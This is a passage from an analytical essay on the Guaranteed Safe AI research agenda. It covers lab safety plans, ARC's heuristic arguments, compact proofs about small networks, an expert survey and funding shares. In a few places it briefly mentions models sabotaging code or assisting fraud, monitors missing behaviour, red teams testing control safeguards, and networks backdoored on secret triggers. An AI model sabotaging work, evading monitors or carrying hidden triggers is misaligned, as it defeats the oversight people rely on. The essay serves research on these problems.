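Google DeepMind also recommends "shields" that verify whether an AI's actions are safe. These resemble a gatekeeper, but they are meant to catch honest mistakes. In its example, an AI running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Google DeepMind expects ordinary safety engineering to prevent most such mistakes, so its plan doesn't cover them. Dalrymple also used an electricity grid as one of his main examples, but he wanted protection even against an AI that might overload the line on purpose. Google DeepMind addresses that danger with training and monitoring.

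Anthropic's alignment researchers made similar choices. The company describes their work as alignment training, evaluation and oversight. Posts on its alignment blog between May and July 2026 include case studies of models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, a benchmark of behaviour that AI monitors fail to notice, and a way to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that developers can switch off. The company took up formal verification in 2026, but applied it to software.

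OpenAI's 2022 agenda focused on automating alignment research, according to Shah and colleagues. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists OpenAI work that includes rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a study of whether models resist attacks better when given more time to compute, and an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models.

### The nonprofits

The best-known alignment nonprofits had their own specialities. METR and Apollo Research tested models for dangerous capabilities. Redwood Research developed the methods for controlling untrusted AI that Google DeepMind later adopted. MIRI, which had once done the most to promote proof, had given up technical work on agents and was calling for AI development to stop. FAR AI was an exception because it hosted the workshop that led to the position paper.

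Redwood's approach and GSAI both try to get useful work out of a powerful AI without trusting it or needing to align it, as Ammann points out in a footnote to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. But they rely on different evidence. To evaluate a control system, a red team instructs or trains a model to attempt something harmful and counts how often it gets past the safeguards. This gives an estimate based on the attacks the red team thought of, whereas a GSAI verifier would give a bound covering every attack the world model allows.

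### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, had aims closer to the coalition's. It wants formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does that a computer can use to predict what the network will do in untested cases. It also funded a team that proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small networks, as Dougherty reported in the newsletter's first issue.

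That team's work shows why proofs about networks are hard. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by replacing the parts of the network it doesn't cover with their average values. If the network still works, the explanation has probably captured what matters. But a proof has to hold whatever the unexplained parts do, so the team had to replace them with their worst possible values.

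Suppose researchers understand one part of a network, which adds 30 to a score. Nobody understands the network's other hundred parts, each of which adds or subtracts 1. The network answers correctly if the total is above zero.

A proof must allow for all hundred parts subtracting at once. The total would then be 30 − 100 = −70, so the proof can't show that the network ever answers correctly.

ARC thinks strict proof is too demanding a standard and proposes heuristic arguments instead. These treat the parts as independent, like a hundred coin tosses, until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. The network fails only if at least 65 of the hundred parts subtract, which has a probability of about 0.2% under this assumption.

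Now suppose somebody discovers that 20 of the parts always act together, adding 20 half the time and subtracting 20 the other half. When they subtract, the understood part has only 10 points to spare, and the other 80 parts can easily use those up. The overall probability of failure rises to about 8%, more than 40 times the first estimate.

Mathematicians use similar reasoning to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. Heuristic arguments give useful answers where no proof is available, but new information can overturn them, unlike a valid proof. They are also least reliable when the hidden connections are there for a reason, for instance because someone trained a network to misbehave on a secret trigger. ARC hopes that good enough explanations would reveal when a network produces a normal-looking answer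 for an abnormal reason. When it set out the idea in 2022, it left the general method for finding and combining such arguments as an open problem.

ARC's objection to strict proof matters little to most of the coalition, who wanted to verify a network's outputs rather than the network itself.

### A survey of 53 experts

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. About half worked at universities.

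Each expert chose one or more of 20 categories and scored the areas in them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. The importance score measured how strongly the expert agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the areas. They received 546 assessments, or about five per area, and dropped 29 areas with too few ratings.

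| Area | Raters | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 3 to 4 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 1 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 11 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |
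| Control theory for AI safety | 10 to 11 | 3.09 | 2.60 | 72 |

The survey lists GSAI under verifiable architectures, with the position paper as an example. The experts thought this area nearly as important as controlling untrusted models but considerably less tractable, though only four people rated the work on control.

Verifiable architectures also divided the experts more than any other area did. Only one set of whole-number scores from the twelve raters fits the average and variance that O'Brien and colleagues published for its tractability. Five raters gave it the top score of 5, one gave it 4, two gave it 3, one gave it 2 and three gave it the lowest score of 1. On importance, seven or eight gave it 5, while three or four gave it 1 or 2. The middling averages therefore come mostly from a mix of strong support and strong opposition.

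Some of that support may have come from the coalition, since O'Brien and colleagues invited the example papers' first authors to take part and the survey was anonymous. They acknowledge that the ranking also favours work that can show results within two years on a modest budget. Twelve raters are too few to show what the field as a whole believed, but their ratings suggest that researchers who knew the area disagreed sharply about it.

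### Reasons for staying out

Few people explained publicly why they had not joined. Hatfield-Dodds was the most direct. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he said he liked the idea of using formal tools to extend current practice and admired the people involved, but didn't believe the agenda's core claims. His reasons were the technical ones he had argued over with Ammann and Omohundro.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote its safety plan, also had a grant budget through Manifund, a funding platform. In July 2024 Dougherty reported, without giving reasons, that Nanda was pessimistic about GSAI and unlikely to make grants in the area. Both men spoke for themselves, not their employers, so their statements show that people at two of the companies doubted its feasibility, but not that those doubts decided company policy.

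The best-documented reason is lack of time. Shah and colleagues write that some approaches could offer more robust theoretical guarantees, but "it is unclear that they will be ready in time". They thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and wanted safeguards that developers could quickly add to existing systems. MIRI had given a similar reason for leaving its theoretical work on agents. Delaney and colleagues quote its doubt that such research would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". That work wasn't GSAI, but the reasoning applies to any long research programme.

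Proponents replied that AI would speed up the modelling and the proofs. A commenter on Ammann's post objected that an AI good enough to make the plan work might arrive too late for the plan to matter. Dalrymple later concluded that his containment method wouldn't be ready in time, which suggests that the companies' worry was reasonable.

Google DeepMind's plan also assumes that AI will improve without sudden large jumps. If so, developers can test each safeguard on the current model and fix its flaws before the next model arrives. They don't need a method that works for an arbitrarily capable AI, and Shah and colleagues leave superintelligence to later research. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" puts less trust in this kind of trial and error, for the same reasons that it distrusts testing alone.

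Both companies also preferred research they could test on existing models. Shah and colleagues say they prioritised areas that already had empirical support. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes finding concrete work "that can be done today" as a central challenge. A red team can already attack a monitoring system and count its failures, but nobody can yet run a comparable test of a gatekeeper for a general AI, because the world model it needs doesn't exist.

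Laboratories may also have stayed out because restricting general-purpose models would hurt them commercially, but the evidence for this is mostly inference by outsiders. Delaney and colleagues looked at what companies stood to gain from each kind of research. Human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, which gave companies a commercial reason to fund it. Research on safety by design was unlikely to improve current products, was hard for regulators to require, and attracted little public attention. Provably safe systems might also be less capable, at least at first. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds, again speaking for himself, called AI that serves only as a tool "uncompetitive". Ammann expected the cost of the approach to fall over time because developers could reuse a world model and a specification across AI systems.

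The rapid adoption of control methods suggests that commercial cost wasn't the whole explanation. Google DeepMind built half its plan around monitors and access restrictions, even though these also limit what a model can do and cost money to run. But a gatekeeper could cost far more, because it would allow only work that somebody could formally specify, while monitors and access restrictions usually leave the model free to chat, write and program.

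Skills and career incentives are the most speculative explanation. Most safety researchers at these companies trained in machine learning, and they might naturally prefer problems that suit their training. The clearest admission of such a bias came from Dougherty, on the GSAI side, who wrote that proof assistants had played a big part in their career and that this made them favour plans that used that experience. Google DeepMind, at least, had the expertise. In July 2024 it announced AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in Lean and came close to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It could have assigned people with these skills to GSAI if it had thought the work worthwhile.

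### Room for both

Ammann replied that GSAI should be one part of an "anytime" portfolio, which would provide the best available safety methods whenever dangerous AI arrived. If it arrived soon, developers would have to rely on testing and monitoring. If it took longer, GSAI might be ready, but only if somebody had already started work on it. She also argued that the methods could be used together.

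Shah and colleagues use the same word, "anytime", to defend concentrating on methods that fit current systems. They also think formal methods deserve some investment, so they disagree with Ammann less than it seems. Their argument is about a frontier company's main safety effort, whereas Ammann's is about what the whole field should support.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes a similarly broad view, listing "guaranteed safety by design" among many priorities. It notes that guarantees could cover only some parts of a system, which would leave fewer parts for people to control themselves. But Bengio, Russell and Tegmark helped write it, so its inclusion of GSAI is not independent support.

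The coalition had not always argued for a portfolio of methods. Tegmark and Omohundro called provable safety the only path that guarantees controlled AI, which leaves other methods a supporting role at best. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates presented GSAI as a complement to current practice while calling that practice irresponsible and inadequate. Even if different people made the two claims, the coalition was inviting company researchers to join while some of its members thought those researchers' existing work couldn't succeed.

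The portfolio argument is a good reason for somebody to work on GSAI, but it doesn't show how many people should. It would also support other long shots, including the brain-copying research that Delaney and colleagues put in the same category. They expected companies' incentives to pursue safety by design to grow little after 2024, and concluded that the work might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities took it up.

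## 2023 to 2026: researchers who crossed over from formal methods

Some researchers moved between the two fields, mostly from formal methods into AI safety. The professors who co-wrote the position paper could do so without changing jobs, because they were applying techniques they had developed over many years. Several younger people changed careers.

### Professors who extended their own work

Clark Barrett specializes in automated solvers, programs that either find an input that breaks a stated property or prove that none exists. In 2017 he and colleagues published Reluplex, which extended such a solver to small neural networks, and used it to prove properties of prototype networks for airborne collision avoidance. The usual kind of artificial neuron is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Reluplex decides a neuron's state only when the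 search requires it, and for many neurons the search never does.

Alessandro Abate works on control systems that behave partly at random. He and colleagues trained neural networks to supply the danger scores for a supermartingale and used a solver to check the scores. Dalrymple's ARIA thesis lists supermartingales as a kind of certificate. Joe Halpern is known for formal definitions of causation. The definition of harm in the position paper's appendix, including its default value, follows his work with Sander Beckers and Hana Chockler.

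Sanjit Seshia and Jeannette Wing mainly contributed research agendas, Seshia in 2016 and Wing in 2020. The agendas set out problems for other researchers to work on but provided no guarantees about AI systems. A professor who already verified drone controllers could sign the position paper without changing their research much.

### People who changed careers

Quinn Dougherty brought experience with proof assistants. In 2025 Dougherty and Ronak Mehta published a benchmark of 4,715 programming problems, each requiring an AI to write a program in Lean and prove it correct. Evan Miyazono is a weaker example of a crossover from formal methods. According to the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit's website, he led initiatives at Protocol Labs, a network of computing projects, before founding Atlas Computing. He organised work on specification tools rather than introducing a new proof technique.

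Jason Gross went from verifying software to trying to prove properties of neural networks. Filan (2025), in episode *40* of his AI safety podcast, introduces Gross as a developer of the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. During his PhD, Gross helped verify encryption code for HTTPS, the protocol that secures web pages. He then worked with Rajashree Agrawal and six others to combine proof with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithm a trained network uses. ARC funded the project.

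### A proof about a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only one layer. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points. On average, the copies gave the right answer for 99.92% of inputs.

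Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from a network's weights with a theorem that, whatever the weights are, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. Gross and colleagues proved the theorems on paper. They measured a proof's length by how much calculation the program needs, since a full proof would include a record of every step.

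The simplest program tries all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and takes about a minute. But each additional number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64, and Gross told Filan that doing the same for 20 numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. At the other extreme, a program can return zero for every network. This bound is always valid but useless, or "vacuous". A program that uses no information about how the network works can only check individual inputs, so proving 50% accuracy means trying about half of them.

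### Why understanding the network shortens the proof

The weights showed that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 47, 47, 47, the 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as each 47, or about 93% of the total.

The network's output is a weighted mixture, so several different wrong numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them could alone. For the input 50, 12, 37, 20, the program checks simpler inputs that keep 50 as the largest number and 20 as the last, and fill the other places using 50, 20 and either 12 or 37, but not both. The last number is treated separately because the network produces its answer from that position. If the network gets all of these simpler inputs right, it must also get the original right.

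The program now has to consider only combinations of three numbers, at most 64³ (262,144) of them. It proved an average accuracy of 95.3%. This is below the true figure partly because the program counts an input as wrong whenever one of its simpler versions fails, even if the network answers the original correctly.

To shorten the proof further, the program has to work with pairs of a largest number and a last number. For each pair, it groups all the third numbers that are well below the largest and assumes the worst case. If that case fails, the whole group counts as wrong.

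Working with pairs also means calculating some quantities separately, which can waste information. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two terms that both depend on the last number. The terms are 0 and 10 if that number is 5, and 10 and 0 if it is 6, so the lead is 10 either way. But a program that takes the lowest value of each term separately gets 0 + 0 and can't show that the right answer wins. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this loss by moving the part of the second term that depends on the shared number into the first. With this correction, the average accuracy proved by the pair-based program rose from 34.9% to 70.2%.

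| Proof | What it uses | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | Nothing about the mechanism | Over a trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | The output is a weighted mixture, and order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | Attention also rises steadily with a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found the same trade-off, with shorter proofs generally giving looser bounds. Shorter proofs also needed a more detailed understanding of the network, and without it their bounds were often vacuous.

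### Assuming the worst about everything else

Ablation means replacing the parts of a network that an explanation leaves out. Agrawal developed "pessimal ablation", the worst-case version that these proofs need, which uses the replacement values that would damage performance most.

This is demanding even when the unexplained parts do almost nothing. The network's attention depends on the product of four matrices (grids of numbers). In that product, one simple pattern, which gives larger numbers more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The rest looks like random noise.

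The program can confirm that the noise is small by multiplying out the matrices. To save that work, it can separate the main pattern from the noise in each matrix, but then it must assume the worst case for how the noise in all four combines. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the simplest version gives a useless bound on accuracy. With better techniques, the average accuracy bound was still only 31.6%.

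Multiplying four small matrices takes little computation, so the shortcut isn't necessary for this network. Larger networks have non-linear steps between their matrices, such as neurons that switch on and off. Gross explained to Filan that a proof must then account for all the ways those steps might interact, which can take as much computation as running the network on every input.

Bounds were also tighter when the explanation was more accurate. Among proofs that treated attention as a single pattern, for example, bounds were tighter for networks in which that pattern was more dominant. A proof can therefore test an explanation as well as the network. Testing explanations became the project's main purpose. Gross said he initially wanted proofs about networks, but they were so hard to obtain that he came to value them more as a measure of understanding.

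### Attempts to scale the method

The 2024 network lacked the layers of on-off neurons that make up much of an ordinary language model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a network with one such layer. The network adds numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had explained most of this kind of network, but not how its 512 neurons carried out their part of the calculation.

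Yip and colleagues found that each neuron calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. The sum of these areas approximates an integral that gives the network's score for each possible answer. The error depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve is. A program can therefore calculate a useful bound on the error from the weights, without trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

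In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to test rival explanations of how neural networks combine two shuffles of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had published these explanations, but neither explanation yielded a useful bound on the networks' accuracy. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues drew on both to develop a fuller explanation, which let them compute a guarantee three times faster than brute force and prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general test of whether an explanation of a network's mechanism is accurate and simple.

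These projects all required people to write a new argument for each type of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which lists Gross as a contact, outlines a way to automate this step. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few features. One general procedure can turn any crosscoder into a proof, by bounding how far its description is from the model's real activity after each layer:

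error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in that layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an error. If K is 3 for each layer, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 0.81 after four layers, even with no new errors. New errors arise when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof handles features one at a time.

The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They trained the crosscoder to rely on one dominant feature at each neuron. In one layer, keeping only that feature preserved 63% of the performance the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder. They obtained useful bounds for individual layers, but the bound for the whole model was still vacuous, and a proof about a frontier model, which is vastly larger, is a long way off.

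Gross didn't expect compact proofs about these models in the form developers currently deploy. He thought proofs might be possible if developers were willing to retrain a model to make it easier to analyse, which could be worthwhile where the stakes are extremely high. His funder, ARC, was more pessimistic. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". ARC also produced a heuristic argument that estimated the four-number network's errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

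### What counts as a result

A lower bound of 70% looks poor to a machine-learning researcher whose tests find that the network is right 99.9% of the time. Gross defended weak but proved claims with the example of a web browser. Suppose someone proves the trivial-sounding claim that the browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. The proof also rules out every attack that lets someone run arbitrary code on the browser, because such an attacker could make it print. Showing that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule out those attacks.

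The example depends on the property being narrow but having no exceptions. With a loose bound on average accuracy, the 30% of cases it doesn't cover could include every dangerous one. Gross thought the same methods could give more weight to rare, harmful inputs, but acknowledged that the bounds might then be much worse.

People from formal methods were also used to a stricter standard of success. Gross pointed out that a program with a small mistake often still mostly works, and a later fix can compensate for it, whereas an almost correct proof is not a proof. But crossing over could mean relaxing that standard. Dougherty noted that no machine had checked the 2024 proofs, yet called the work "a big leap forward" and doubted that putting them into a proof assistant would add much.

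Gross thought interpretability researchers often explained too little of a network, for example only the parts responsible for one interesting behaviour on a small set of inputs. Checking such an explanation can take about as much computation as running the network on those inputs, so by his measure it compresses very little. He wanted researchers to explain the whole network on all its data and to pay more attention to non-linear steps.

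ARC preferred a measure that doesn't require proof. It is the surprise left in a network's behaviour after someone has explained it, plus the number of bits needed to state the explanation. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs "true". There are 256 possible inputs, and if each output were a coin toss, getting "true" every time would carry 256 bits of surprise. But one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other, and the final output is "true" if either half is. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. This explanation is a proof, but ARC would also accept one that only made the result less surprising.

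Working on compact proofs persuaded Gross that people who want guarantees should usually verify an AI's outputs instead of the AI. For a critical system, he would have a general model write a smaller, verifiable program and use that program in the system instead of the model. Filan objected that aviation still relies on pilots and air traffic controllers, apparently because nobody can write programs that do their jobs as well. Gross accepted that some high-stakes work might need a system too complicated to verify this way. He suggested that AI could rebuild such a system from simpler parts, but had no example.

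### From research to companies

Gross and Agrawal founded Theorem, a company that uses AI to verify software and has since worked with Anthropic. In 2025 Gross believed that AI models could already reason well enough for most software proofs, and that the remaining problems were mainly engineering. People had typically needed 10 to 100 lines of proof for every line of code. At that rate, verifying the 30 million lines of Linux would take 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. Long proofs could also be slow to check. In his PhD thesis, Gross had estimated that one proof would take more than 4,000 millennia to check, and he blamed such delays almost entirely on inefficient proof assistants.

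Barrett moved into business too. By October 2026 he was co-founder and co-chief executive of &Truth, a start-up in Palo Alto, according to Cade Metz of *The New York Times*. The company is building AI systems that use Lean to verify software in hours or days rather than the years human experts would need, though people still have to write the specifications.

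## 2023 to 2026: who paid, and what share of safety funding it was

Most of the traceable money for guaranteed-safe AI came from the British government through ARIA, which budgeted £59 million (about $77 million at $1.30 to the pound) for its Safeguarded AI programme. The largest traceable private donor was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for him and a few other donors, listed about $5 million between 2023 and 2026 for groups working on formal models or proofs for AI safety.

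These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because ARIA's is a budget that it may never fully spend, while SFF's is a sum of recommended grants, a few of which may not be made. For most of the grants described here, the public record doesn't show how much money reached the recipients.

### ARIA's £59 million

ARIA announced its funding one call at a time. In April 2024 it offered theory teams up to £3.5 million in total for their first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 theory teams, including one led by Alessandro Abate, so ARIA made more awards than it had planned.

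*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, won funding in April 2025 to apply the methods to real systems. Funds for Companies, a website that lists grant calls, puts the funding at £5.4 million for this first phase and £8.4 million for a second phase about a year later. If ARIA awarded the whole £5.4 million to those nine teams, they received an average of £600,000 each.

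The largest single award, £18 million from ARIA, was meant for machine learning. Up to five teams would share £1 million while they spent three and a half months preparing full proposals, and one of them would then receive the £18 million (ARIA, 2025). ARIA cancelled the £18 million award when the programme changed direction, which freed about 30% of the original budget for other work. ARIA's programme page still lists the budget as £59 million.

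These calls total £9.9 million, or 17% of the budget, excluding the cancelled award and the second phase of applications. ARIA has certainly committed more than that, because the total also excludes the software platform, renewals for the theory teams, six teams studying the programme's social and legal side, and the cybersecurity projects that followed the change of direction.

### Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

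SFF asks a panel of "recommenders" to estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. The donor decides how much weight to give each recommender, and software turns the estimates into proposed grants. The process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes, so one or two supporters on a panel could significantly affect a small field's funding.

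In July 2024 Dougherty reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had "some GSAI folks as panelists this year". According to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the main round had twelve recommenders, six of whom agreed to be named. None of those six co-wrote the position paper. Dougherty may have meant some of the six anonymous recommenders, members of a smaller hardware panel, or sympathisers who hadn't signed the paper.

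The main round did not favour GSAI. The clearest GSAI-related beneficiary was the Topos Institute, Atlas Computing's partner, which received $213,000 of an expected $19.86 million, or about 1%. The whole grant came from a side panel concerned with freedom, and the main panel recommended nothing for Topos.

Tallinn also made gifts outside the application process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists two to Topos in 2024: $300,000 for its modelling software, CatColab, and $100,000 for general support. Another gift, of $4 million, went to Mila, the Montreal institute where Yoshua Bengio worked, for "Safe AI for Humanity". It was three times the total SFF listed from 2023 to 2025 for the groups counted here as working on formal models or proofs. The listing doesn't show how much of it was for research on guarantees.

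Another 2024 round funded work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms built into AI chips that would let outsiders verify compliance with agreements about AI without seeing private data. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) puts the expected total at $4.1 million. About $2.7 million came from Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute and $0.4 million from another donor, Blake Borgeson. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* confirms that the institute took part. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs trustworthy hardware of roughly this kind, but "verification" in this round mostly means checking whether someone has kept an agreement, which needn't involve a mathematical proof.

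A funder's announced total can be much larger than the amount recipients have received. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives an expected total of $34.92 million, but only $6.74 million had reached recipients when SFF announced the results. A further $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. In the 2026 round, matching pledges made up $418,000 of the $643,000 listed for Topos.

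In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a donor to the SFF round. He provided about 31% of that year's $3.7 million for the groups in the table below. Atlas received the largest grant, nearly $2.8 million. It was the first grant to Atlas on SFF's list, and it came after Miyazono had broadened Atlas's strategy.

### The sums by year

| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Status |
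|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tallinn, through SFF | Tegmark's group at MIT | $223,000 | Recommended |
| 2023 | Tallinn, through SFF | Topos Institute | $73,000 | Recommended |
| 2024 | ARIA | Safeguarded AI programme | £59 million | Total budget, including all the ARIA rows below |
| 2024 | ARIA | Theory teams | Up to £3.5 million | Announced for the first year; teams chosen |
| 2024 | Tallinn, through SFF | Topos Institute | $613,000 | $213,000 recommended; $400,000 listed as gifts |
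| 2024 | Tallinn | Mila | $4 million | Listed as a gift |
| 2024 | Tallinn, Future of Life Institute, Borgeson | Nine hardware projects | $4.1 million | Recommended |
| 2025 | ARIA | Nine application teams | £5.4 million | Announced; teams chosen |
| 2025 | ARIA | Applications, second phase | £8.4 million | Announced; ARIA later changed the scope |
| 2025 | ARIA | Up to five machine-learning teams | £1 million | Announced, to prepare proposals |
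| 2025 | ARIA | One machine-learning organisation | £18 million | Announced, then cancelled |
| 2025 | Tallinn, through SFF | Topos Institute | $220,000 | Recommended; $20,000 depends on matching |
| 2025 | Tallinn, through SFF | James Payor's research | $202,000 | Recommended |
| 2026 | Tallinn and Moskovitz, through SFF | Atlas Computing | $2,776,000 | Recommended |
| 2026 | Tallinn and Moskovitz, through SFF | Topos Institute | $643,000 | Recommended; $418,000 depends on matching |
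| 2026 | Tallinn and Moskovitz, through SFF | James Payor's research on the foundations of formal verification | $207,000 | Recommended |
| 2026 | Tallinn, through SFF | Stanford project on Lean verification for safe AI | $75,000 | Recommended; $40,000 depends on matching |

The table leaves out general grants to organisations that did some GSAI work among much else. For example, SFF recommended more than $3 million for FAR AI in the first half of 2023, but very little of that can have been for GSAI. The table also has no figure for the Beneficial AI Foundation, which sponsored the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit. The summit's website doesn't give the amount.

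Topos Institute's *Supporters* page lists Tallinn, Borgeson, SFF, ARIA and Atlas. If Atlas paid Topos out of a grant from Tallinn, adding up the two organisations' income would count that money twice.

### The total to compare it with

The best recent estimate of total giving comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of donors compiled in mid-2026. Its entries add up to about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The Bulletin describes many of its numbers as best guesses, and some money passes through two funders and gets counted twice.

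A rough total for AI safety funding in 2023 is about $100 million, using 2022 figures for Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022 and the Long-Term Future Fund about $5 million. SFF spent about $13 million on AI safety in the first half of 2023, and its recommendations for the second half come to about $11 million for all causes.

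These totals include policy work, training programmes and journalism as well as technical research. They exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated at $32 million a year in 2023 (range $19 million to $54 million).

### The share

A narrow definition of GSAI funding covers ARIA's programme, Tegmark's group and Topos. This somewhat overcounts the funding, because Topos also does other mathematics. A wide definition, meant to cover all formal verification with an AI safety purpose, adds Atlas, James Payor's research and the Stanford project. It overcounts Atlas's share, because Atlas's plans now include biosecurity.

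ARIA's budget also has to be divided between years. Spread evenly over four years from 2024, it comes to £14.75 million a year, or about $19.2 million. Because the Bulletin counts only philanthropy, ARIA's money must be added to the total as well as to the GSAI figure. The narrow calculation for 2025 is then:

(19.2 + 0.2) ÷ (550 + 19.2) = 19.4 ÷ 569.2 = 3.4%

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
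| Total philanthropy for AI safety | $100 million | $550 million | $1.8 billion (expected) |
| Narrow, without ARIA | $0.3 million (0.3%) | $0.2 million (0.04%) | $0.6 million (0.04%) |
| Wide, without ARIA | $0.3 million (0.3%) | $0.4 million (0.08%) | $3.7 million (0.2%) |
| Narrow, with ARIA | $0.3 million (0.3%) | $19.4 million (3.4%) | $19.8 million (1.1%) |
| Wide, with ARIA | $0.3 million (0.3%) | $19.6 million (3.4%) | $22.9 million (1.3%) |

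Including ARIA changes GSAI's share of safety funding far more than the choice of definition does. In 2025, including ARIA multiplies the narrow share by about 85, while switching from the narrow to the wide definition hardly changes the share. If ARIA's turn towards verified software puts its programme outside GSAI proper, the narrow share for 2026 falls from 1.1% to 0.04%.

The narrow share for 2025 also depends on how the budget is spread. Spreading it over three years instead of four gives 4.5%, and over five years gives 2.8%. Counting only the £6.4 million for the first application teams and the machine-learning proposals gives 1.5%, which is too low because other ARIA teams were also working that year. Counting the whole £59 million in 2025 gives 12%, but leaves nothing to count in 2026.

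Adding ARIA but no other public money to a philanthropic total also overstates GSAI's share. If governments spent another $100 million on AI safety in 2025, the share would drop from 3.4% to 2.9%. Restricting the total to technical research raises the share. If half of all philanthropy went to technical work, the narrow share would be about 6.6% in 2025 and 2.2% in 2026. The true proportion is uncertain, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates.

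### Did the share rise or fall?

With ARIA included, the share rose from 2023 to 2025 because ARIA opened its first funding call in April 2024. It then probably fell because other giving is growing so quickly. Even if only half of the expected increase in philanthropy arrives in 2026, the share falls to 1.9%. After this fall, it is still several times higher than in 2023.

Excluding ARIA's funding, the recorded share fell between 2023 and 2025. The wide share then partly recovered, mostly because of the Atlas grant. These changes are weak evidence of a trend, since the sums are so small that one grant can reverse the direction.

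The recorded private sums are also minimums, because they leave out whatever LawZero raised, the Beneficial AI Foundation's own grants, and any awards for formal verification from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences or the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Coefficient's awards could change the total most, since 1% of its 2025 giving would be $4 million, more than nine times the wide private figure for that year. Schmidt Sciences could change it less, because it gave only about $10 million to AI safety in 2025. Each additional $10 million for GSAI would raise its share of safety funding by about 1.8 percentage points in 2025 and about half a point in 2026.

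Errors in the total affect the share less. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of SFF's money that year went to AI, but the Bulletin appears to include all of it in the total. Correcting this changes the 2025 share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The evidence suggests that GSAI received a few per cent of AI safety funding at its height in 2025, and that ARIA supplied most of the money on record. The share can't be calculated precisely for any year. Neither published estimate gives a total for 2024, when the Mila gift and the hardware round added $8.1 million in neighbouring areas.

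### What dependence on a few funders did

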